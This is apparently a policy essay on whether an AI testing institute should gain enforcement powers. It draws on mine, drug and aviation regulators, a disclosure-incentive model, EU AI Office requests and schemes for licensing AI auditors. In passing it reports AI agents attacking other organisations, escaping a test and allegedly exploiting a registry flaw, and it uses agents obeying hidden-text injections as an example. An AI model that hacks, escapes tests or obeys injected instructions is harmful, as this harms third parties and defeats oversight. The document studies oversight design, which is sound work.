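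In the United States, expertise alone did not give agencies regulatory powers. The Bureau of Mines understood mine explosions for decades before it could order anyone out of a mine. Expertise mattered more once public pressure had built up, when Wiley's chemists could give campaigners analyses of the medicines they wanted regulated. An AI institute could prepare for similar pressure by keeping good records of the flaws it finds, including those that companies decline to fix. It would also need permission to show those records to legislators.

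Research and enforcement eventually separated in both American cases, but for different reasons. At the Bureau of Chemistry, agricultural research had to compete with law enforcement for money and attention. The Bureau of Mines had a conflict of interest because it both promoted an industry and policed it. Aviation separates incident reports from enforcement for a third reason, which is to keep people reporting their mistakes. A supervisor inside the US Commerce Department would face the same conflict as the Bureau of Mines. Separating research from enforcement need not deprive the supervisor of testers, since the FDA kept its own laboratories after the Bureau of Chemistry was split. In November and December 1959, its chemists worked around the clock to test the whole cranberry crop for a weedkiller.

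The AI regulator that the House of Commons committee proposed most resembles the medicines model, in which scientists can stay out of the final decision but ministers can ignore their advice. Under the committee's plan, however, the regulator, not a minister, would decide individual cases, so the UK institute's advice on a particular company might be harder to set aside for political reasons.

### What does not carry over to AI agents

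The four bodies mostly dealt with companies, clinics and mines inside their own country. A coal mine cannot move abroad to avoid an inspector, and foreign medicines had to pass through a port, where officials could stop them. A British supervisor of AI agents, however, would have to deal with models that American companies run on computers outside Britain.

Those technologies also changed more slowly. What the Bureau of Mines learned about explosions in its early years was still useful when Congress let it issue orders in 1952. If an AI institute waited even five years for such powers, most of its tests would be obsolete, and so would the models it had tested, though its staff's methods and judgement would stay useful for longer than their results.

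Earlier regulators could also identify what they were regulating more easily. A chemist could take a jar of jam from a shop and compare its contents with the label, and a medicine kept the same formula from one packet to the next. An AI agent can change when its developer updates the model, when a platform adds a tool or when a user grants it new permissions, so a licence for one version may be a poor guide to the version people are using a month later. IVF is a slightly closer comparison, because its regulator licenses clinics and their work instead of approving a fixed product, though a clinic, unlike an AI agent, has an address that inspectors can visit.

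Deaths in mines were also easy to count and hard for politicians to ignore. The worst known incidents with AI agents in 2026 involved stolen access and compromised computers, and much of the evidence came from the developers. Such incidents may not produce the same pressure for a law unless someone is required to report them.

### Bodies that did not last or gained no powers

These four cases don't show how often a testing body becomes a regulator. The origins of successful regulators are well documented, but the only records of a committee that advised a ministry for six years and then closed may be in an archive. A collection of well-known histories will therefore make conversion look more likely than it is.

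Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is a recent example of a body that gained no powers, and it never got its intended independence. Promises from ministers, including the one they made about the UK institute, are therefore weak evidence that a statute will follow.

Testing programmes with legal powers could also fail. In 1848 Congress passed a law against bad imported drugs, after American soldiers in Mexico had received fake malaria medicine. Customs laboratories were supposed to enforce standards of purity and strength, but Janssen recounts that support dwindled and the programme faded away. The 1906 Act came nearly 60 years after the 1848 law.

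The Bureau of Mines was a research body that lost its powers and was later closed. In 1973 its enforcement work moved to a separate agency, which still exists, and the bureau kept its laboratories. In 1995 Congress voted to close the bureau and hand its programmes to other agencies, according to ETHW's *U.S. Bureau of Mines*.

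## Whether enforcement powers would cost developers' cooperation

Most of what the AI institutes know about unreleased models comes from companies they cannot punish. If an institute could fine those companies, they might stop handing over early models or admitting that a fix had failed. Even with the power to demand documents, the institute would then lose information it did not know to ask for.

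However, *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) notes that relying on companies' goodwill raises fears that the institutes will not be impartial. Enforcement powers would be worth some lost goodwill if officials then learned about a greater number of dangerous flaws, and got more of them fixed, than they do now.

### When it pays to share

A company might discover that hidden text can make its agent forward users' invoices. Telling the authorities could bring help with the repair and credibility with customers, but it would also take staff time and risk a leak. If the company has no duty to disclose the flaw, it will share it when the net benefit is greater than the extra penalty it expects as a result.

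If the law requires disclosure, the company also considers C, the penalty it expects for hiding the flaw, and shares what it knows when B + C > P.

An institute without powers cannot impose either penalty, so a company tells it about the flaw whenever B is positive. In this invented example, the law requires disclosure and the institute can fine companies. A company that discloses the flaw has a 30% chance of a £20 million fine, so P is £6 million. The fine for hiding the flaw is £40 million, so C depends on how likely officials are to find the flaw. The table compares a willing company, for which B is £2 million, with a reluctant one, for which B is minus £2 million.

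| | Willing company | Reluctant company |
|---|---|---|
| No powers | Shares (2 > 0) | Hides the flaw (−2 < 0) |
| Powers, with a 5% chance of finding a hidden flaw | Hides the flaw (2 + 2 < 6) | Hides the flaw (−2 + 2 < 6) |
| Powers, with a 25% chance of finding a hidden flaw | Shares (2 + 10 > 6) | Shares (−2 + 10 > 6) |

If the institute has a 5% chance of finding hidden flaws, it loses the willing company's information and gains nothing from the reluctant one. The willing company shares again once the chance passes 10%, and the reluctant one starts sharing once it passes 20%, so at 25% the institute hears from both. A supervisor that can fine companies but has few ways to discover what they hide could therefore know less than an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation.

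Inspections, access to logs and tips from employees would all raise the chance of discovery. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool.

Supervisors can also change the other two quantities. Wills argues that supervisors' discretion encourages cooperation, because companies know that being forthcoming can earn them lighter oversight. In the model, this lowers P and may raise B. The effect depends on companies believing that the supervisor will still reward candour after an embarrassing incident, when politicians may want a large fine.

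The model leaves out two ways a company could cooperate less without breaking the law. It might answer every question accurately but volunteer nothing. It might also stop looking for flaws, since it cannot conceal flaws it doesn't know about. The law would therefore need to require testing as well as disclosure.

### Pilots who would not report to the regulator

The United States has tried collecting aviation safety reports both with and without the regulator in charge. In December 1974 an airliner crashed in Virginia, killing 92 people. The following spring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules, invited pilots and others to report hazards and their own mistakes. It promised not to discipline them for most unintentional violations.

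Most aviation organisations opposed the scheme. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began on 15 April 1976. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites congressional testimony that the number of reports rose about tenfold.

The FAA had already offered a similar waiver of discipline under its own scheme, so the waiver alone cannot explain the rise. The change of recipient probably mattered a great deal, but two other changes may also have contributed. The FAA agreed to remove the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft from the database, and the main aviation organisations then recommended the new scheme to their members.

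Pilots feared punishment, but they also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. An AI institute without enforcement powers could lose companies' trust in the same way if politicians chose which of its results to publish.

An earlier FAA scheme gives more direct evidence about immunity. From 1968 to 1971 the agency collected reports of near misses between aircraft. It withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. Eisenbraun takes this account, too, from congressional testimony. It is plausible, but the witnesses included representatives of pilots and controllers who wanted to keep immunity in the NASA scheme.

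The NASA scheme made enforcement harder. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, told Congress that immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank report forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

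Bond wanted to abolish the waiver but settled for narrowing it. From July 1979 it protected only the person who had filed the report, and only if that person had no earlier violation on record. The FAA could still investigate and record that person's violation, but could not fine them or suspend their licence.

The scheme continued under the narrower waiver. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives an increase from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. These figures don't show how many people would have reported under the old terms, but pilots evidently still thought the protection was worth having.

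The reports also helped the FAA fix hazards. One night a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then directed him over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that figure. His was the second such report, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. Reports of near misses with AI agents could reveal similar patterns, but only if several companies send them to the same place.

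The comparison between pilots and AI developers is limited. A pilott who reports a mistake risks a personal licence, while a developer is a company with lawyers, shareholders and a product to sell. A pilot may also be the only person who knows about a mistake, whereas an AI company usually has logs that a supervisor could demand. The history is therefore probably a better guide to how a company's engineers would respond to enforcement powers than to how its board would.

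### Random inspections in California

Inspections can improve safety even where employers would rather not have them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The study detected no loss of jobs or sales among the inspected employers.

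The study was not a true randomised trial, because the researchers did not know the full list from which officials had drawn the 409 workplaces and had to find similar ones for comparison. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate" in a review with the same title as the study. The review found that the two groups had shown similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

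Levine and colleagues measured injuries through workers' compensation claims, not how much employers told inspectors. Claims could in principle have fallen because people hid more injuries. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding only those would have reduced the number of claims proportionally more than their total cost. Instead, the cost fell proportionally more than the number, although the estimates are imprecise. The study suggests that a supervisor can make companies safer without their goodwill, but it does not show that companies would remain candid with the supervisor.

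An AI supervisor would also find it harder to know what to inspect. An experienced inspector can see that a machine lacks a guard, but may need an engineer's help to find the few lines in an agent's logs that explain a leak. A loss of candour would therefore probably hinder an AI supervisor more than it hindered California's inspectors.

### What developers share with Brussels and London

The same developers deal with the EU AI Office, which has enforcement powers, and the UK institute, which has none. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. But a company that declines to sign must show compliance another way, so a signature may reflect convenience more than willingness to cooperate.

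OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other organisations before the public knew. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official confirming this just before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The prospect of those powers evidently did not stop either company from reporting the attacks, and it may have encouraged them.

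In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These companies resemble the reluctant company in the model, because inviting them to talks had not worked. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, Arab48 reports. The replies may not be adequate, but the requests seem to have reached companies that informal talks had not.

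OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the office documents voluntarily after the summer's attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. A voluntary institute could also have asked for more, but the companies could have refused without penalty. But the office's authority over these incidents is uncertain. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a product reaches the market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official argued that the Act can still apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

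OpenAI's incident reports show how a company can limit what it discloses even under a legal duty. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not its agents' use in May of RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed the incident in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company also filed nothing about a German-language website that its agents had turned into a message board.

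The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but does not make clear how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI may have thought it had nothing to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A clearer threshold would probably produce more reports than a larger fine would.

The UK institute has done better than the AI Office at getting models early. It received Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the AI Office did not. Narayan, the British AI minister, called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said that only the United States shared it, according to ITPro.

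Developers appear to give models to the UK institute, which cannot punish them, and documents to the European Commission, which can, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of enforcement powers because the two bodies differ in other ways that matter. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models in September 2026. The UK institute already had years of practice, so Anthropic had less reason to send Mythos Preview to the Commission, which was not yet ready to test it.

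Timing also makes the evidence harder to interpret. The AI Office could not fine anyone in April, but developers knew that it soon could. The UK institute has worked under a government that promised binding rules in 2024, so developers who cooperated with it also faced some threat of law. American policy, such as the White House's September request to test new models first, also affects the UK institute's access.

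Comparing what the same companies told the AI Office before and after 2 August 2026 would be more informative. If voluntary briefings became rarer or vaguer while legally required reports stayed the same, that would support the worry that enforcement powers reduce cooperation. The office could publish yearly counts of both. The summer's attacks could still distort the comparison, because companies had more to report and officials were paying closer attention.

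### Support for regulation and actual conduct

Some developers say they want binding rules. Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. A few days later, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories agreed to do more on safety, after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination on better standards. That month, OpenAI also published further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, along with a new internal procedure for reporting incidents sooner.

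These statements make it less likely that OpenAI would refuse on principle to deal with a regulator. But a company can want a national law because it would bind competitors or replace conflicting state laws, and still give officials no more than the law requires. Nine days after the Reuters article, Euractiv reported that the Commission had confirmed OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems. That conduct is better evidence of how the company treats an unclear reporting duty than its support for regulation, though it is only one company's response to one law.

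Officials' public statements can also discourage candour. When some people in the industry warned that AI might wipe out humanity, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied that such warnings could be marketing, but that a company should not sell a system it calls very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Her reply is reasonable, but a developer's lawyers might conclude that the company should describe its risks more cautiously. A supervisor that wants frank risk assessments should make clear that an alarming one will lead first to questions and repairs, not automatically to a ban.

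### Keeping testers and enforcers apart

A government could leave testing with an institute and give another body the power to fine developers, as the House of Commons committee has proposed for Britain. The aviation history suggests that two separate organisations would work better than two teams within one. The FAA promised not to use pilots' reports against them, but many pilots did not trust an agency that also punished people. An AI supervisor that kept its testers' files from its enforcement staff would need developers to trust the same kind of promise.

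Separation can also leave the regulator unaware of a dangerous flaw that the testers know about. NASA handles a similar problem by forwarding reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities, with names attached, and notifying the people who sent them. An AI institute could likewise be required to alert the regulator when a flaw puts people in immediate danger, or when a company misses an agreed deadline for fixing a flaw. Companies would know these exceptions in advance, but each one added would make them more careful about what they shared.

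The regulator would also need its own ways to find out what developers hide. Otherwise, the chance of discovery might stay near the 5% in the example, and developers could satisfy the friendly institute while ignoring the regulator.

### Protected reports

NASA protects pilots who file safety reports by removing their identities. Staff first check each report for crimes and accidents. An analyst may phone the pilot for details, then removes names and other identifying information and returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot. The FAA says it has agreed not to ask for identities and that NASA has agreed not to reveal them. Federal regulations also prohibit using these reports for enforcement, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*.

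This scheme would suit the thousands of businesses that use AI agents. A travel agency could report that its agent had nearly sent a customer's invoices to a stranger, and analysts could look for similar cases elsewhere without recording the agency's name. Individual engineers could also use it, which might bring in warnings that their employers would not send.

Anonymity would protect the largest developers much less. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of a model's abilities or of an unusual test could identify the developer. To protect these companies, the law would have to limit what officials may do with their reports.

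The protection should cover near misses and flaws that a company finds before they cause harm. Companies should still have to report serious incidents, since people outside the company may need to act quickly. NASA's scheme similarly excludes accidents. The boundary would be hard to draw for AI agents, because a company might not know for weeks whether a leak had reached anyone.

### Test results as evidence

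Under use immunity, the authorities cannot use a report against the person who sent it, but they can punish the same violation with evidence from elsewhere. Transactional immunity prevents any punishment for the violation. Reynard, then director of the NASA scheme, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

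In the model, effective use immunity reduces P to zero, because disclosing a flaw no longer adds to the penalty. The willing company would then share even if officials never found hidden flaws, and the reluctant one would share once officials had more than a 5% chance of finding them. Transactional immunity would make P negative, because a report could save a company from a fine it would otherwise face. Companies would then have a reason to report everything that might look like a breach, as the airline with the blank forms had realized. Use immunity is therefore the safer choice for an AI statute.

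Protecting test results from use in enforcement would still cause disputes over where evidence came from. Suppose testers tell a regulator that an AI agent follows instructions in hidden text, and the regulator then demands the company's logs. The company could argue that the regulator knew what to look for only because of the protected test. The aviation rule also covers information derived from a report. This gives pilots strong protection, but a similar rule for AI would give a well-funded developer plenty to litigate. A statute could reduce the problem by letting the regulator use any records that companies must keep and supply regularly, even if a protected test first drew its attention to them.

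The protection should apply to fines for past conduct, but not to orders to fix a flaw. If a test shows that an agent is leaking invoices, the regulator should be able to use the result to have the agent's email function switched off that day. Companies would still have some reason to hide such a flaw, since losing the function for a month could cost more than a fine. The regulator could reduce that cost by letting a company that reports a flaw early propose its own repair first, as long as users are safe in the meantime.

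## Accrediting, certifying or advising instead of supervising

An institute without the power to fine companies or give them orders could still influence which AI agents people trust. It could test agents against a published standard, approve private firms to do the testing, or advise regulators that already have those powers. In industries such as medical devices, private laboratories and auditors do much of the checking, and governments mainly decide which of them are competent.

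### From a standard to a certificate

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets requirements set by a law or technical standard. An accreditation body first decides whether an assessor, such as a laboratory or auditing firm, is competent and impartial enough to do this. The assessor then examines the developer's product or procedures and issues a certificate if they pass. It carries out periodic checks afterwards, called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it finds serious failings. The accreditation body also keeps checking the assessor.

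Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish rules for these organisations. ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers firms that certify products. Companies can already seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. A travel agency's supplier could hold that certificate and still sell an AI agent that forwards customers' invoices to strangers, because the assessor examines the supplier's procedures for finding and fixing such faults, not how often they occur.

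The EU's AI Act uses a similar chain for the few high-risk systems that need an outside assessment. In each member state, an authority designates assessors, known as notified bodies because the state notifies the European Commission of their names. A notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses and must audit them periodically. Certificates for the sensitive uses that the Act lists last at most four years.

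### Why an institute should not approve its competitors

ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditation bodies from offering services they accredit others to provide. EU law also prohibits national accreditation bodies from competing with assessors, and the AI Act applies a similar rule to the authorities that designate notified bodies.

If the UK institute both certified agents and approved private laboratories to certify them, it could reject a laboratory that threatened its position, or write the criteria to favour its own tools. Even if it did neither, a rejected laboratory would have reason to suspect it. If an approved laboratory passed an agent that later leaked invoices, the institute would also have to admit that its approval had been a mistake. No outside body would check the institute's own tests.

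The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the US center both evaluate AI systems itself and license private auditors, who would have had to submit their benchmarks and methods for its approval. A reasonable argument for combining these jobs is that officials who never test models may not recognise a bad auditor. But the center could keep its skills by repeating a sample of the auditors' tests, which would check their work without competing with them.

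### Testing against a pass mark

An institute acting as an assessor would have to use its evaluations to pass or fail products. For example, it might pass an agent only if the agent forwards private data in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with hidden instructions. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. They would also have to keep the test instructions secret and replace them as attackers found new ones.

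Unlike a private assessor, a public one does not need developers' fees, and the UK institute has tested more unreleased models than most private firms are likely to see. But if the law made certificates compulsory, an institute with about 100 staff could delay releases across the market. A pass would also tie the government's reputation to a private product, and officials might hesitate to publicise a flaw in an agent they had just approved. The British government avoided this problem in 2023 by saying that its institute would not certify any system as safe.

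This role would therefore suit a narrow class of products defined by a clear criterion, such as agents that can make payments above a certain amount.

### Licensing private auditors

An institute that licensed auditors could reach more companies with fewer staff. The June House draft called these auditors independent verification organizations. Developers with revenues above $500 million would have had to hire one and give it access to unredacted records, employees and systems. The auditor would have reported to the center twice a year. The center could have ordered extra audits and revoked an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified proved too dangerous. Officials would still have had to issue any orders themselves, since American law limits how much power the government can give private bodies.

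Under the draft, auditors would have judged whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. That standard was vague, and two competent auditors could disagree widely about whether a developer met it. The draft would also have protected licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Auditors might be unable to get insurance without some protection, but such broad protection would give them less to lose from careless work.

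California passed a milder scheme, Senate Bill 813, in September 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, these auditors may charge the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Companies do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

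An earlier version offered developers much more. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). That would have given developers equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for the most lenient certifier.

The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. The law might not cover a test of whether a shopping agent obeys hidden text if no state rule requires the company to prevent this behavior.

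BSA, a software industry group, still called the auditor scheme premature, although it welcomed late amendments that removed a proposed state commission and state-written safety standards. Those amendments made the scheme easier for companies to accept, but they also made a designation less meaningful, because auditors now propose their own benchmarks and one might pass an agent that another would fail.

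On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria by May 2027 and finish key work on the register by that December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In November, a state report recommended compulsory audits against baseline standards set by the state, with licensed auditors giving regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported on 26 November that Newsom's office had since drafted legislation, which he wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he left office.

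The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less independent, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors. A president who can dismiss the head of the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors it accredits, though perhaps not their findings.

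| Scheme | Must developers have audits? | Who would choose the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, large ones | The developer |
| California's 2026 laws | No | The developer |
| California's November proposals | Yes, large ones | The developer, or possibly the state |
| Federal clearinghouse plan | Companies opt in to the fees | The clearinghouse |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

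Auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to please them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's experts therefore suggested considering whether officials should assign auditors.

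The best evidence on this idea comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The plants had to have their pollution audited, and under the existing system each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

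The experiment chose 233 of the plants at random, assigned them auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

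This is strong evidence that the way companies hire auditors can corrupt an audit. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI agent. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical limit, whereas two teams testing an agent may choose different attacks without either making a mistake.

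Random assignment would also be harder with AI, because only a few firms can audit a frontier developer and some of them will have worked for it recently. A licensing body could still set the fees, pay auditors from a common fund and choose among those without a conflict of interest. An institute could repeat perhaps a fifth of the auditors' tests, chosen at random and without advance notice. This would use the institute's expertise well without requiring it to issue certificates.

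#### Breast implants with a valid certificate

Auditors can also miss a fraud because they see only what a company shows them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

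The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since required unannounced audits of makers of such devices at least once every five years.

A dishonest AI developer could fool an auditor more easily than PIP did, by supplying a safer version of an agent than the one it sells. The auditor could guard against this by buying access as an ordinary customer and comparing the two versions. It would also need the right to see purchase records, logs and internal test results without notice, because a certificate for the developer's procedures means little if the developer does not follow them.

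### Lending testers to regulators

An institute could also leave certification to others and advise the bodies that already regulate AI's users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) works this way. Under the country's 2018 security rules for essential services, regulators such as Ofgem, which oversees energy companies, can demand information and impose penalties. The NCSC has no such powers, but it gives the regulators technical advice and wrote the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of security outcomes they use to judge companies.

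The NCSC also offers a model for keeping companies candid. In a 2023 memorandum with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, the NCSC confirmed that it would not pass on what a company tells it about a cyber incident without the company's consent. The regulator agreed to encourage companies to work with the NCSC, including by looking at how cooperation could reduce their penalties. An AI institute could make a similar agreement with each regulator, with an exception for urgent dangers.

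Advising has clear advantages when AI agents are involved. If a travel agency's AI agent leaked invoices, the data protection regulator could demand the logs, and the institute could work out whether the fault lay in the model or in a tool. The regulator would still make the decision, so the institute would not need lawyers to defend orders in court.

But advice works only if the regulator has enough power and chooses to use it. Some faults fall outside every existing regulator's remit. A regulator with authority may still ask its questions too late or ignore the answers. A law could require regulators to reply publicly within a set time when the institute warns of a serious fault.

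New York has separated testing from legal duties in a different way. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and access to the state's AI computing partnership. From January 2027 the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the university centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists will have no right of access to unreleased models. If the state gave them confidential incident reports under strict rules, they could look for patterns that a company's published framework would not reveal.

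### Certificates for agents that change every week

If a developer updates an agent every week and an assessor tests it once a year, 51 of the year's 52 versions go untested. Most of the updates may be harmless, but the assessor cannot know that from the annual test.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning after their release, it exempts changes that the company planned and documented in the original assessment. A certificate for agents could work similarly. It could cover an agent with a named model, a fixed list of tools and a spending limit of £100, and allow small updates that pass agreed automatic tests. Adding a payment tool, changing the model or raising the limit would require a new review.

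Under continuous assessment, the assessor would run those tests on every update and watch for problems between updates. If each simple test run cost five cents, repeating the 3,000 runs each week would cost $150. Automated tests could miss new kinds of attack, so the assessor would also need logs, incident reports and some human testers.

The House draft shows how hard it is to make formal reporting fast enough. An auditor would have had seven days to tell the center that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and the developer would have had another seven to say how it would respond. An agent updated weekly could change twice in that time. If an agent is sending out private files, the assessor should notify the regulator the same day and let the developer comment afterwards.

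Interaction between agents is the hardest thing to certify. Testing every pair among 30 agents would take 435 set-ups, not counting groups of three or changes to the agents' tools. An assessor could more realistically check whether each agent verifies instructions from other agents, keeps usable logs and stops when told to. These precautions would limit the damage from unexpected cooperation, but the assessor still couldn't guarantee that individually safe agents would behave safely together. An assessor hired by one developer also has no right to see other companies' logs, so a public body would have to look for failures that spread between companies.

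California's experts also considered stationing auditors inside frontier laboratories, an idea in Newsom's September order, as described in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. An on-site auditor could examine a risky update before customers received it, and might hear engineers' concerns about it. The auditor could also grow too close to the developer's employees, so the licensing body would need to rotate auditors. Even a vigilant auditor would have to persuade the developer to withhold the update or find a regulator with the power to stop it.
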